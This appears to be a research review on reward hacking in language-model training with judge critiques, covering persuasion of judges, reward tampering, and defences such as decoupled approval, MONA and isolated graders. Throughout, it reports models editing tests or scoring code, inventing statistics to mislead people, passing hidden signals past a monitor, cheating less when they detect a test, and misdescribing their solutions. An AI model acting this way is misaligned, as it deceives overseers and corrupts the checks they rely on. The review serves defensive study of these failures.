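Many of the worst exploits are hard for a judge to describe. A judge that accepts a lone bracket is unlikely to recommend one, and the judges in the refusal experiment presumably could not have reported that self-praise swayed them. A critique could still reveal such a weakness by accident. In the college-essay experiment, for example, the judge praised vivid descriptions that the revision had barely added. A policy that read enough praise like this might learn that it can satisfy the judge without doing the work.

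Critiques could also make exploitation less likely. In the loophole experiments, exploits took hold only on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to these problems, so an accepted exploit stood out from its group and received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have on an easy problem. If critiques help the policy produce more good answers, exploits stand out less and the optimiser has better answers to reinforce. But the same judge may write one critique that helps in this way, by leading to a sound ending for the piano story, and another that does the opposite, by recommending a letter.

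*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that knowledge of the grading criteria can lead to exploits. The researchers gave a large teacher model the rubric for each scientific question and told it to maximise its score without mentioning the rubric. A smaller student model, which never saw the rubric, learned to imitate the teacher's answers and then went through reinforcement learning on rubric scores. By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the student's answers for references to the rubric or claims about their own quality. In one answer, the student said it had included a full derivation and written at least 7,000 words. The judge gave full marks for the derivation, which was missing. When the researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers and ignore such claims, the student's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

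Another student learned from a teacher with the same rubrics, but it wrote its own answers, and training moved its next-word probabilities towards the teacher's. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading barely changed its score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's complete answers sometimes contained claims of compliance, which the first student copied and reinforcement learning then amplified. In another run, they dropped the instruction to maximise the score, and the student that imitated complete answers exploited the grading differently, by writing outlines that earned credit for content they lacked.

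So both students received information about the grading criteria, but only one picked up the habit of claiming to have met them. Self-distillation from critiques resembles the riskier method in that it trains the policy on complete answers written with access to the judge's comments. But the policy writes those answers itself, and the optimiser pushes it away from the ones that score badly. This protects the policy only to the extent that the judge can recognise unfounded claims to have met the criteria.

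### Training with the criteria shown or hidden

No published experiment appears to have trained two copies of a policy that differ only in whether they read the critiques. The nearest comparison, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), is between two rubric-based methods that use the same training questions, judge and reward. Ordinary rubric training hides the criteria from the policy. The other method, RuscaRL, comes from *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) and puts some of the criteria in the policy's prompt. The number of criteria varies between answers in the same group, and the method gradually withdraws them during training.

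The researchers tested the medical policies on criteria that physicians had written and that were not used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, applied these criteria. Training with hidden criteria raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the usual kind of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Training with visible criteria lowered the score on the physicians' criteria just as much. Showing the criteria also made little difference on the other benchmarks.

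| Benchmark | Untrained | Criteria hidden | Criteria shown, then withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 49.2 | 64.6 | 63.7 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 27.9 | 35.0 | 34.0 |
| HealthBench | 26.1 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Average of seven benchmarks | 39.2 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

The damage to the medical answers seems to have come from how the reward added up the criteria. It scored each criterion separately, so a policy could miss the most important advice and make up the points by meeting easier criteria. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. After training with hidden criteria, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Grouping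 the same criteria so that several had to be met at once undid about a third of the damage. A policy can find easy points like these from its scores, which would explain why hiding the criteria didn't prevent the problem.

In writing, by contrast, the equivalent held-out score rose by 16 points during ordinary rubric training, and two judges working without a rubric preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's in nearly every pair. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish why, and no person graded the writing. Still, it would be wrong to assume that training a policy on story scores must make its stories worse.

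The rubric comparison is only weak evidence about critiques, because a critique could teach the policy far more about its judge. A rubric states what a good answer should contain and is written before the policy answers, while a critique records one judge's reaction to one answer, including that judge's preferences and errors. RuscaRL also withdraws the criteria during training, which may limit what the policy learns from them. For stories, the closest thing to a comparison is Song and colleagues' writing experiment. Policies trained with critiques scored higher under a second judge than those trained with ordinary GRPO, but the training methods differed in more than access to the critiques.

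A direct test would compare two copies of a policy, one that reads its judge's critiques and one that sees only scores. It could add a third copy that reads equally good critiques from a critic with no say in the score. People or a held-out judge would grade all three. If both copies that read critiques gamed the judge more than the one trained on scores alone, the cause would probably be detailed feedback in general. If only the copy that read its own judge's critiques gamed the judge more, the cause would be what those critiques reveal about the judge, and a developer could avoid the problem by having one model write the critiques and another give the scores.

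## Can a policy persuade or tamper with the judge that criticises it?

A policy that has read a critique of its piano story can raise its score without fixing what is wrong. It can add the sensory detail that its judge rewards. It can keep the dead father's phone call and attach an author's note saying that the call is magical realism, which may lead the judge to stop penalising it. If it has tools that reach the training software, it can change the score directly.

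Adding detail satisfies a judge's taste, and a policy can learn to do that, and much stranger tricks, from scores alone. The author's note is persuasion because it changes the judge's opinion of the story without changing the story. If the note wins over this judge but makes the story no better by other standards, it is evaluator-specific persuasion. Changing the score is reward tampering, which means influencing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task better. In their survey, Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish between exaggerating surface features, manipulating the judge, and rewriting tests or logs, and they expect policies to move towards rewriting tests or logs as they become more capable.

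The defences also differ. A judge with different preferences may not reward the added detail. Deleting the note and scoring the story again shows how much the note raised the score. Keeping the scoring software out of the policy's reach prevents tampering, but the policy can still include the note.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed that training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, now long out of date. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems.

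For the questions, the reward came from a model of human preferences, trained either on people's verdicts on similar arguments or on general comparisons of chatbot responses. For the programs, it came from the two easiest tests for each problem, because people who checked programs in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts.

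| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted before training | Wrong answers people accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. The trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own small tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

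When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. People also had only three minutes to check a claim against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and they might have caught more with more time.

The models learned to satisfy a proxy, but what they learned also led people who took no part in training to accept these wrong answers. Persuasion is therefore not always specific to one evaluator, since an invented statistic can convince anyone who doesn't check it. A held-out judge would catch an author's note that exploits one model's quirks, but it might accept a false claim as readily as the first judge did.

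### Convincing a weaker model

Later work found the same problem with a language model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each solution was right, and the policy received only these verdicts. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, because the judge accepted more and more wrong solutions. *Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) showed that an agent's account of its own work can also sway the judge evaluating it.

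Kenton and colleagues also tried adding a critic, played by the same policy, that earned reward for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts then stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held. But in early runs the critic also learned to persuade. Its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. A policy that learned from critiques like the early ones would learn which objections convince the judge, whether or not they were sound.

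In one version of the debate, the policy read the critique and wrote a rebuttal before the judge decided. This is the closest these experiments come to a policy arguing with its critic, and the results don't suggest that reading objections must make a policy more misleading. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the policy exploited it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. But an ordinary critique-and-revise episode has no opponent with a reason to expose a bad rebuttal.

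When there is no opponent, the critique shows the policy which objection to overcome, and the next critique may show that an argument worked. Suppose the judge writes that the author's note "resolves the contradiction" and raises the score. Self-distillation would then train the policy to add such notes to its first attempts, to answer an objection that nobody has raised yet.

### Changing how the score is produced

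In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering from gaming a badly designed reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function directly, by changing the program that computes the reward or the program's output. Researchers often call this wireheading. An agent can also tamper with the feedback used to train or update the function. One of their hypothetical agents receives updates from its manufacturer but designs its own update, which gives everything the maximum reward. They treat false inputs as a separate problem, as when a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to make it seem that it has arrived.

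By these definitions, an author's note that sways a judge with fixed weights is gaming, because the judge has not changed. If the developer later retrains the judge on that exchange and the new judge is more lenient towards notes, the policy has influenced the feedback that shapes its reward. A counterfeit verdict is harder to classify. A story that ends with a fake report from the judge, giving the story a 10, might persuade the real judge to agree, or it might cause the program that extracts the score from the judge's text to pick up the wrong number. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found policies learn to impersonate their judges.

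A small grid world shows how updates to a reward function create an incentive to interfere. The agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles turns the rewards for rocks and diamonds on or off. An agent that maximises all the reward it will observe turns both rewards on and collects everything. An agent that plans to protect its current reward function avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe a third design, which evaluates its plans with its current function and ignores the possibility that the function will change. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

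Language models can also tamper with rewards. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues gave a model a hidden space for reasoning and trained it on deliberately flawed rewards that encouraged known bad habits such as flattery. They showed that such a model can manipulate the files that define its reward function. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that those files were not the ones used to train the model.

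A year later, models were showing this behaviour without anyone deliberately setting up flawed rewards. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that tried, often successfully, to raise their scores on software tasks by modifying the tests or the scoring code. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents still hack their tests and reason explicitly about fooling the grader, sometimes while citing the instructions that forbid it.

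Isolating the grader works well against direct tampering. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, found attempts to exploit the grading in 38 of 2,912 trials by fourteen models. One model edited the tool that collected its changes, to hide edits it was not allowed to make. No such tampering raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the source and the checking code.

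*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Part of the improvement may depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which its author calls very tentative work, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

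Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. peralice at first believed the descriptions and suspected the automated graders of flagging honest work. Isolating the grader would not have prevented this persuasion.

A policy that only writes stories can influence the judge's input and memory, and the training data for later versions of the judge, even though it has no test files to edit.

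### Choosing a first draft for the critique it will draw

When a policy gets a critique and a second attempt, its first attempt affects the critique, which in turn affects the second attempt. Whether the policy learns to exploit this influence depends on how the developer combines the two attempts' scores.

Suppose it could begin with any of three drafts of the piano story. The numbers are invented for illustration.

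| First draft | First score | Revised score | Total | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best story it can write | 7 | 8 | 15 | 1 |
| A plain story that invites a request for sensory detail | 6 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| A story with the phone call left in on purpose | 3 | 8 | 11 | 5 |

If training rewards the total, the plain story earns more. The policy gives up a point on the first draft to get a critique it can easily satisfy. If the revised story deserves a 10, the policy has planned well, much as an author might show an editor a rough draft to get advice on one scene. But it is a hack if the judge overrates sensory detail and the revised story is no better than an 8.

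If training rewards only the improvement, the policy does best by planting the phone call and then removing it. The revised story is no better than the one it could have reached from its best draft, and the first draft is much worse. A developer might hope to avoid this by rewarding the total and adding a bonus for improvement. With first score $r_0$, revised score $r_1$ and a bonus of weight $k$, the reward is

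$$r_0 + r_1 + k(r_1 - r_0) = (1-k)\,r_0 + (1+k)\,r_1.$$

The best draft and the sabotaged one both lead to a revised score of 8, so their rewards differ only in the term $(1-k)\,r_0$. If $k$ is below 1, the better draft gets a higher reward. At $k = 1$ the first score has no effect, and above 1 the policy gets more reward by making its first draft worse.

An undiscounted sum of rewards can also leave a policy with no incentive to be right the first time. If a right answer earns 1 and ends the exchange, the policy earns 1 whether it is right on its first answer or its second. Discounting the reward for the second answer would restore the incentive.

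Song and colleagues' self-distillation subtracts the average score of the first attempts from each revised score. Weak first attempts make this difference larger, but the policy is not rewarded for writing them, because the difference only determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the words of the revision.

### Judges that remember or learn

If the judge remembers the exchange, the first draft can affect the second score in another way. Suppose the judge adds a point for every correction it recognises from its own critique. If the policy submits its best draft, it gets only vague advice and earns 7, then 8 for the revision, for a total of 15. If it plants two spelling mistakes in that draft, which together lower the score by half a point, it earns 6.5. It then corrects both and ends up with the same final story, but the revision now earns 8 plus 2, for a total of 16.5.

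The policy might not even need to make the corrections, since the judge in the college-essay experiment gave credit for changes that the author had barely made. But in that experiment, a longer memory did not always produce a clear gap between the judge's scores and human scores.

Everitt and colleagues analyse such incentives by drawing arrows from each action to everything it can affect. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a path runs from its action through that thing to its reward. If the judge has no memory, the first draft can affect the second score only through the critique and the revision. Memory adds a direct path from the first draft to the second score. But a path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the judge might ignore what it remembers.

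Retraining the judge makes the effect last beyond the episode. Suppose the current judge favours sensory detail, and the policy exploits this by habitually writing plain drafts and then adding such detail in revision. If the developer trains the next judge on these exchanges and labels each revision as better than its draft, the next judge will also learn to favour sensory detail.

Ordinary GRPO would not reward the policy for deliberately influencing how its judge is retrained, because it scores each answer before the retraining happens. A policy that already acted to increase its future rewards might do so anyway. *Alignment Tampering* argues that a policy can steer training on human preferences towards a bias, such as promoting a brand, without poisoned data or any awareness that it is in training. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and judges that adapt to each other often end up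 with the same blind spots.

### Scoring a draft that the policy did not use

One remedy is to separate the answer that can influence the judge from the answer that earns the reward. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) introduced a method, decoupled approval, in which the agent picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks its supervisor to rate the other, and only that rating trains the policy.

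Suppose the action it carries out tampers with the feedback and adds an amount $c$ to any rating. The action it asks about, $k$, then gets its true rating $\delta(k)$ plus $c$, and the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big].$$

The last factor is always zero because the action probabilities must still add up to one after any change to the weights. Tampering therefore adds noise to training but does not systematically push the policy towards more tampering.

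Uesato and colleagues tested tampering in a simulated building where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback the agent receives, and the agent can move the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ratings of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
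| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in ways that the detector missed. Most of the improvement came from rating each action by its expected long-term value and training only on that rating, which removed the incentive to set up later tampering. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The ratings came from a network that had learned from untampered rewards, so they were probably much better than a person's would be. Training took about 100 million steps.

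To apply this to critiques, a developer would have the policy write two first drafts for the same prompt. The critic would comment on one, the judge would remember it, and the exchange would continue from there. The judge would score the other draft, and only that score would train the first attempt. If the draft used in the exchange flattered the judge into adding two points to every score, the scored draft would gain two points whatever it contained, and the effect would average out.

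Decoupling fails if the live draft's influence on the judge favours some answers over others. For example, a live draft might convince the judge that stories should end with a letter. The judge would then raise its scores for drafts with that ending more than for other drafts, and training would reinforce the ending. An author's note in the scored draft would also still influence the judge, because the judge has to read the draft to score it. Decoupling also requires extra drafts, and the judge has to rate a draft without seeing what it would lead to.

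### Training each attempt on its own reward

*MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), deals more directly with the incentive to set up a later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step for rewards that arrive later, whereas MONA trains each step only on its own reward, which can include an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can see in advance.

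One MONA experiment has almost the same structure as a critique-and-revise episode. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. It also earned reward for writing valid tests, but not for covering every case. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that a poor program could pass. Under MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

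In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewritten text. The experiment was designed so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to signal nationality through tone, presenting the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The monitor that read the rewrites didn't notice. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without using nationality. A first draft could carry hidden signals to a later step in the same way.

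For critiques, MONA would train the first draft and the revision each on its own score. In the table of piano drafts, the policy would then start with its best story, because neither the plain draft nor the draft with the planted phone call would earn anything from the revision. The judge could add credit for a draft that seemed likely to attract useful advice, if it did so before seeing the revision.

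The loan experiment shows why that condition matters. Farquhar and colleagues tried rating each rewrite by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The policy learned to influence the fixed copy through tone, and the hack returned. Rewarding drafts by how well a fixed model revises them would likewise favour drafts that steer the revision towards a high score.

MONA's main drawback is that the policy cannot learn a good strategy whose value the overseer does not foresee. If an odd, unfinished draft reliably led to a better story, the policy would learn to write it only if the judge recognised its promise. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough for developers to rely on detecting and correcting hacks. MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. The author's note persuades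 the judge in the same answer that earns the score, so a policy trained with MONA could still learn to write it.

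## Is it safer for a model to write its own critiques?

A policy that critiques its own answers never reads another model's comments, so it cannot learn an outside judge's tastes from them. How much this protects against reward hacking depends on how the developer uses the self-critique. If the policy uses it only to revise a draft, a separate judge scores the result, and the policy can still game that judge. If the self-critique also sets the reward, the policy influences its own score. In both cases, the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. A model that saw nothing wrong with the dead father's phone call when it wrote the piano story may see nothing wrong with it on rereading.

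### Can a model find its own mistakes?

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether models put into words the flaws they can detect. They trained models to summarise one aspect of a passage, to answer yes or no when asked if a summary had a flaw, and to write critiques of summaries. They then chose the better of two summaries, using either the model's yes-or-no judgements or how serious human readers found its critiques. The yes-or-no judgements led to better choices, and larger models did not close the gap. The models apparently detected flaws that their critiques left out, although some of the gap may come from cues that aren't flaws, such as a particular writer's style. On two simpler tasks, including addition, the critiques worked better.

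The larger models could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries, while the smallest could not. But writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best may have worked even better.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) made self-critique part of training. A model trained only to be helpful answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a principle from a written list, and revised it. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the revised answers. Scheurer and colleagues did something similar with summaries, but humans wrote the comments. In *Constitutional AI*, the reward came in a second stage, from a preference model trained partly on an AI's comparisons of answers, and not from the critiques. *Self-Refine* (2023) used no training, only three prompts that had one model draft, comment and rewrite until it met a stopping condition.

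Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that much of the reported benefit of self-correction came from outside help. They had models answer a question, review the answer and try again, up to twice. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers used the answer key to stop once an answer was right, as some earlier studies had done.

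| Model and test | First answer correct (%) | After two self-reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The models often replaced correct answers with wrong ones because they could not identify which of their answers were correct. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options look plausible, and the request to review an answer may itself have led GPT-3.5 to switch. Huang and colleagues also found that *Self-Refine*'s gain on a constrained writing task depended on a weak first prompt. With the full instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

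Training has since changed this result. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewarded a model for correcting its own attempts, and on competition mathematics its second answers became 4.4 points more accurate than its first. The model fixed somewhat more of its wrong answers than before training (14.5% against 9.5%), but the larger change was that it made correct answers wrong far less often (1.4% against 15.8%). Fine-tuning on ready-made pairs of wrong and corrected answers worked much worse. A model trained that way could repair programs it was given, but it got worse at correcting its own.

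Models may already have had some of this ability. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' reasoning and found that open-weight models often corrected them before finishing the answer, even without training in long reasoning. The claim in Huang and colleagues' title is therefore out of date, at least for mathematics. Their diagnosis has held up better, since much of the work on recent systems goes into teaching a model to recognise when its answer is right.

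### Rewarding an accurate assessment of a proof

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs and assess them. When they simply asked an earlier version to do both, it tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

The researchers trained the verifier first. Mathematicians gave each proof a score $s$ of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors, and 0 if it had fatal ones. The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof and its own score $s'$, and received a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$. It could therefore get full reward for scoring a bad proof correctly even if it had invented the flaws in its analysis. So the mathematicians also graded a set of analyses, and the researchers used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the flaws in an analysis exist and justify the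 score. After the researchers added the meta-verifier's assessment to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses, as estimated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss in scoring accuracy.

The policy then learned to write a proof followed by a self-analysis $Z$ with its own score $s'$. Its reward, if the answer has the right format, is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}(Z),$$

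where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the grade for the self-analysis. If that grade is 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting failure pays something, but less than any sound proof. The best plan is to find the flaws and repair them before submitting.

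However, the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which can differ from honesty. Suppose the policy detects a fatal flaw in its proof that the verifier would miss with probability $q$. If the meta-verifier would approve either analysis, the second term averages $0.24(1-q)$ when the policy admits the flaw and $0.24q$ when it claims that the proof is sound. Admitting the flaw gives a higher average reward only if the verifier catches such flaws more than half the time.

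So this kind of self-critique teaches the policy about an outside judge, much as feedback modelling does. Shao and colleagues intend this. They want the model to be "explicitly aware of its reward function", and their prompt includes the grading criteria and a warning that they will catch and penalise cheating. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) applies the idea to open-ended requests, where the model learns to predict an outside judge's scores for several qualities of its answer. For a proof, the judge's standard is validity, which is worth learning. But a policy trained to predict a story judge's scores would also learn that judge's preference for sensory detail, even if it never read the judge's critiques.

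The system depends on the experts' scores for accuracy, though less directly as training goes on. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels with automatic ones. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. A proof got a 1 if no analysis found a valid flaw. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with expert opinion, but a proof would also get a 1 if the verifier never detected its flaw. The verifier and policy are closely related, since each policy starts from the verifier's weights and later verifiers start from a model that can both write and check proofs.

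The final results suggest that this did little harm. Human experts who graded the proofs found that the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. These scores took a lot of computing, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each proof, and up to 16 rounds of refinement. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its own proof.

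### Ranking its own stories

Creative writing can't be verified the way a proof can. For such tasks, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward in which the model compares its own answers in pairs, using rubrics for qualities such as clarity and engagement. Moonshot first trained the model to judge answers using preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, in the hope that better judgement there would carry over to subjective work. Those tasks ground the critic's judgement of creative writing only indirectly. Practice at finding arithmetic errors might help a critic notice a contradiction in a story's plot, but it can't settle whether the story needs a particular descriptive detail.

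*AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, gives a formula for turning such comparisons into a reward. For $K$ candidate answers, answer $k$ earns

$$R_k = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} r(k, j),$$

where $r$ is 1 if the critic prefers $k$ to $j$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A piano story that beats two of its three rivals gets 2/3. *AudioRSI* multiplies this by a weight $\alpha$ and adds it to a reward for the correct final answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, any $\alpha$ below 1 lets the critic choose among correct answers but never lift a wrong answer above a correct one. A story has no such term to hold the critic in check.

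In pairwise comparison, the rewards in a group always average one half as long as the critic's verdicts don't depend on the order of the answers, so a model can't raise its average by judging its own answers leniently. The critic's preferences can still drift. If it came to prefer stories that end with a letter, such stories would win more often while the average stayed at one half. The developer would also lose a warning sign, because over-optimisation would no longer appear as a rising reward.

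Kimi K2 did well on open-ended tasks. It scored 85.0% on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, but Liu and colleagues' refusing policy scored 89.6% on the same benchmark. Blind votes by users are better evidence. After more than 3,000 of them, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall in July 2025. These results reflect all of K2's training, so we can't tell from them how much the self-critique reward contributed.

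### Self-preference and shared blind spots

Many language models rate their own writing more highly than other judges do, a tendency known as self-preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites evidence that self-preference is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own output. But on one benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found biases ranging from +90% to −38%, so some models rated their own writing lower than other judges did.

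Self-preference, a model's bias toward its own work, cancels out in ordinary GRPO because the policy writes every answer in the group. It would matter in a group like those in *POLARIS*, which include a story by a human author.

Errors that the model cannot detect are harder to remove. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a Gemma model that judged its own mathematics often learned to accept more of its wrong answers. The effect was larger in the main experiment, where a small Qwen model trained on its own verdicts about answers it had written without reasoning first. It went from accepting 72% of its answers to accepting 94%, while only about 20% were correct. When the researcher trained on correctness instead, accuracy rose slightly and the acceptance rate did not inflate in this way. An outside judge would not necessarily have been safer, because the wrong answers also fooled models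 from other companies.

The possible damage depends on how often the policy is right. If $a$ is its accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers it rejects, then the accepted share exceeds the true accuracy by

$$(1-a)f - am \le 1 - a.$$

A policy that is right 84% of the time can overestimate its accuracy by at most 16 points. When the researcher let the model reason, its accuracy reached 84% and it overestimated that accuracy by about 9 points. Self-judgement is riskiest on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where a developer most wants it to improve.

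The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only about 1% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was given. The model could already solve these problems, but seeing a plausible answer misled it. The method needs a judge that can do the task, and it made a smaller model worse at choosing between programs. It also needs a task with a single right answer. For stories, a model could instead commit to a rubric in advance, but *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) points out that a model rewarded for meeting its own rubric might write trivial criteria, so its method also scores the answer against an outside rubric.

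### Self-reward over many rounds

The model in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) scores its own answers, and those scores are used to train its next version, which then scores its own answers too. If the model wrongly accepts a kind of answer, training makes that kind more common and also changes how the model judges. Developers can keep the judge from changing by freezing it, as *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) does when it tests self-scoring, but the policy can still find a frozen judge's weaknesses.

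In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training a model on its own evaluations improved its reasoning at first. The researchers kept training well past the point where accuracy levelled off, and accuracy then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to get wrong solutions approved. Giving the evaluator the correct answer on just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

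Rewards without written critiques fail in similar ways. *Co-RL* (2026) tested methods that reward a model for being confident or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, and all became unstable. When a Qwen and a Llama model supervised each other instead, training stayed stable, and both ended about 22 points above the majority-agreement method on MATH-500. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reproduces the collapse in a mathematical model, where the self-assessed reward reaches 0.999 as accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The collapse happens in that model because training on one problem changes the answers to others, so a mistake can spread.

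However, *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned nearly as much from judging itself as from judges with up to 30 billion parameters, on tasks that included medical and scientific questions. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model's reasoning improved steadily when it was rewarded using only rubrics the model had proposed. Random rewards brought no improvement and some sudden drops, so the rubrics did contain useful information. These findings are compatible with the late collapses, since a model's judgement of its own work can be good enough to learn from for a while. A developer who relies on that judgement needs some outside check to know when to stop.

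### Self-praise and admissions

If a grader reads the self-critique along with the answer, the policy can use the critique to persuade the grader, just as it could use an author's note on the piano story. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict how a computer environment would respond can learn to add praise for itself to its predictions. The model's developers based part of the reward on fixed rules that praise cannot influence.

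Kimi K2's rubrics forbid any sentence that explains why the response is good. They also penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong", and Moonshot acknowledges that the model may overstate its certainty as a result. A ban on self-assessment removes useful admissions of uncertainty as well as self-praise.

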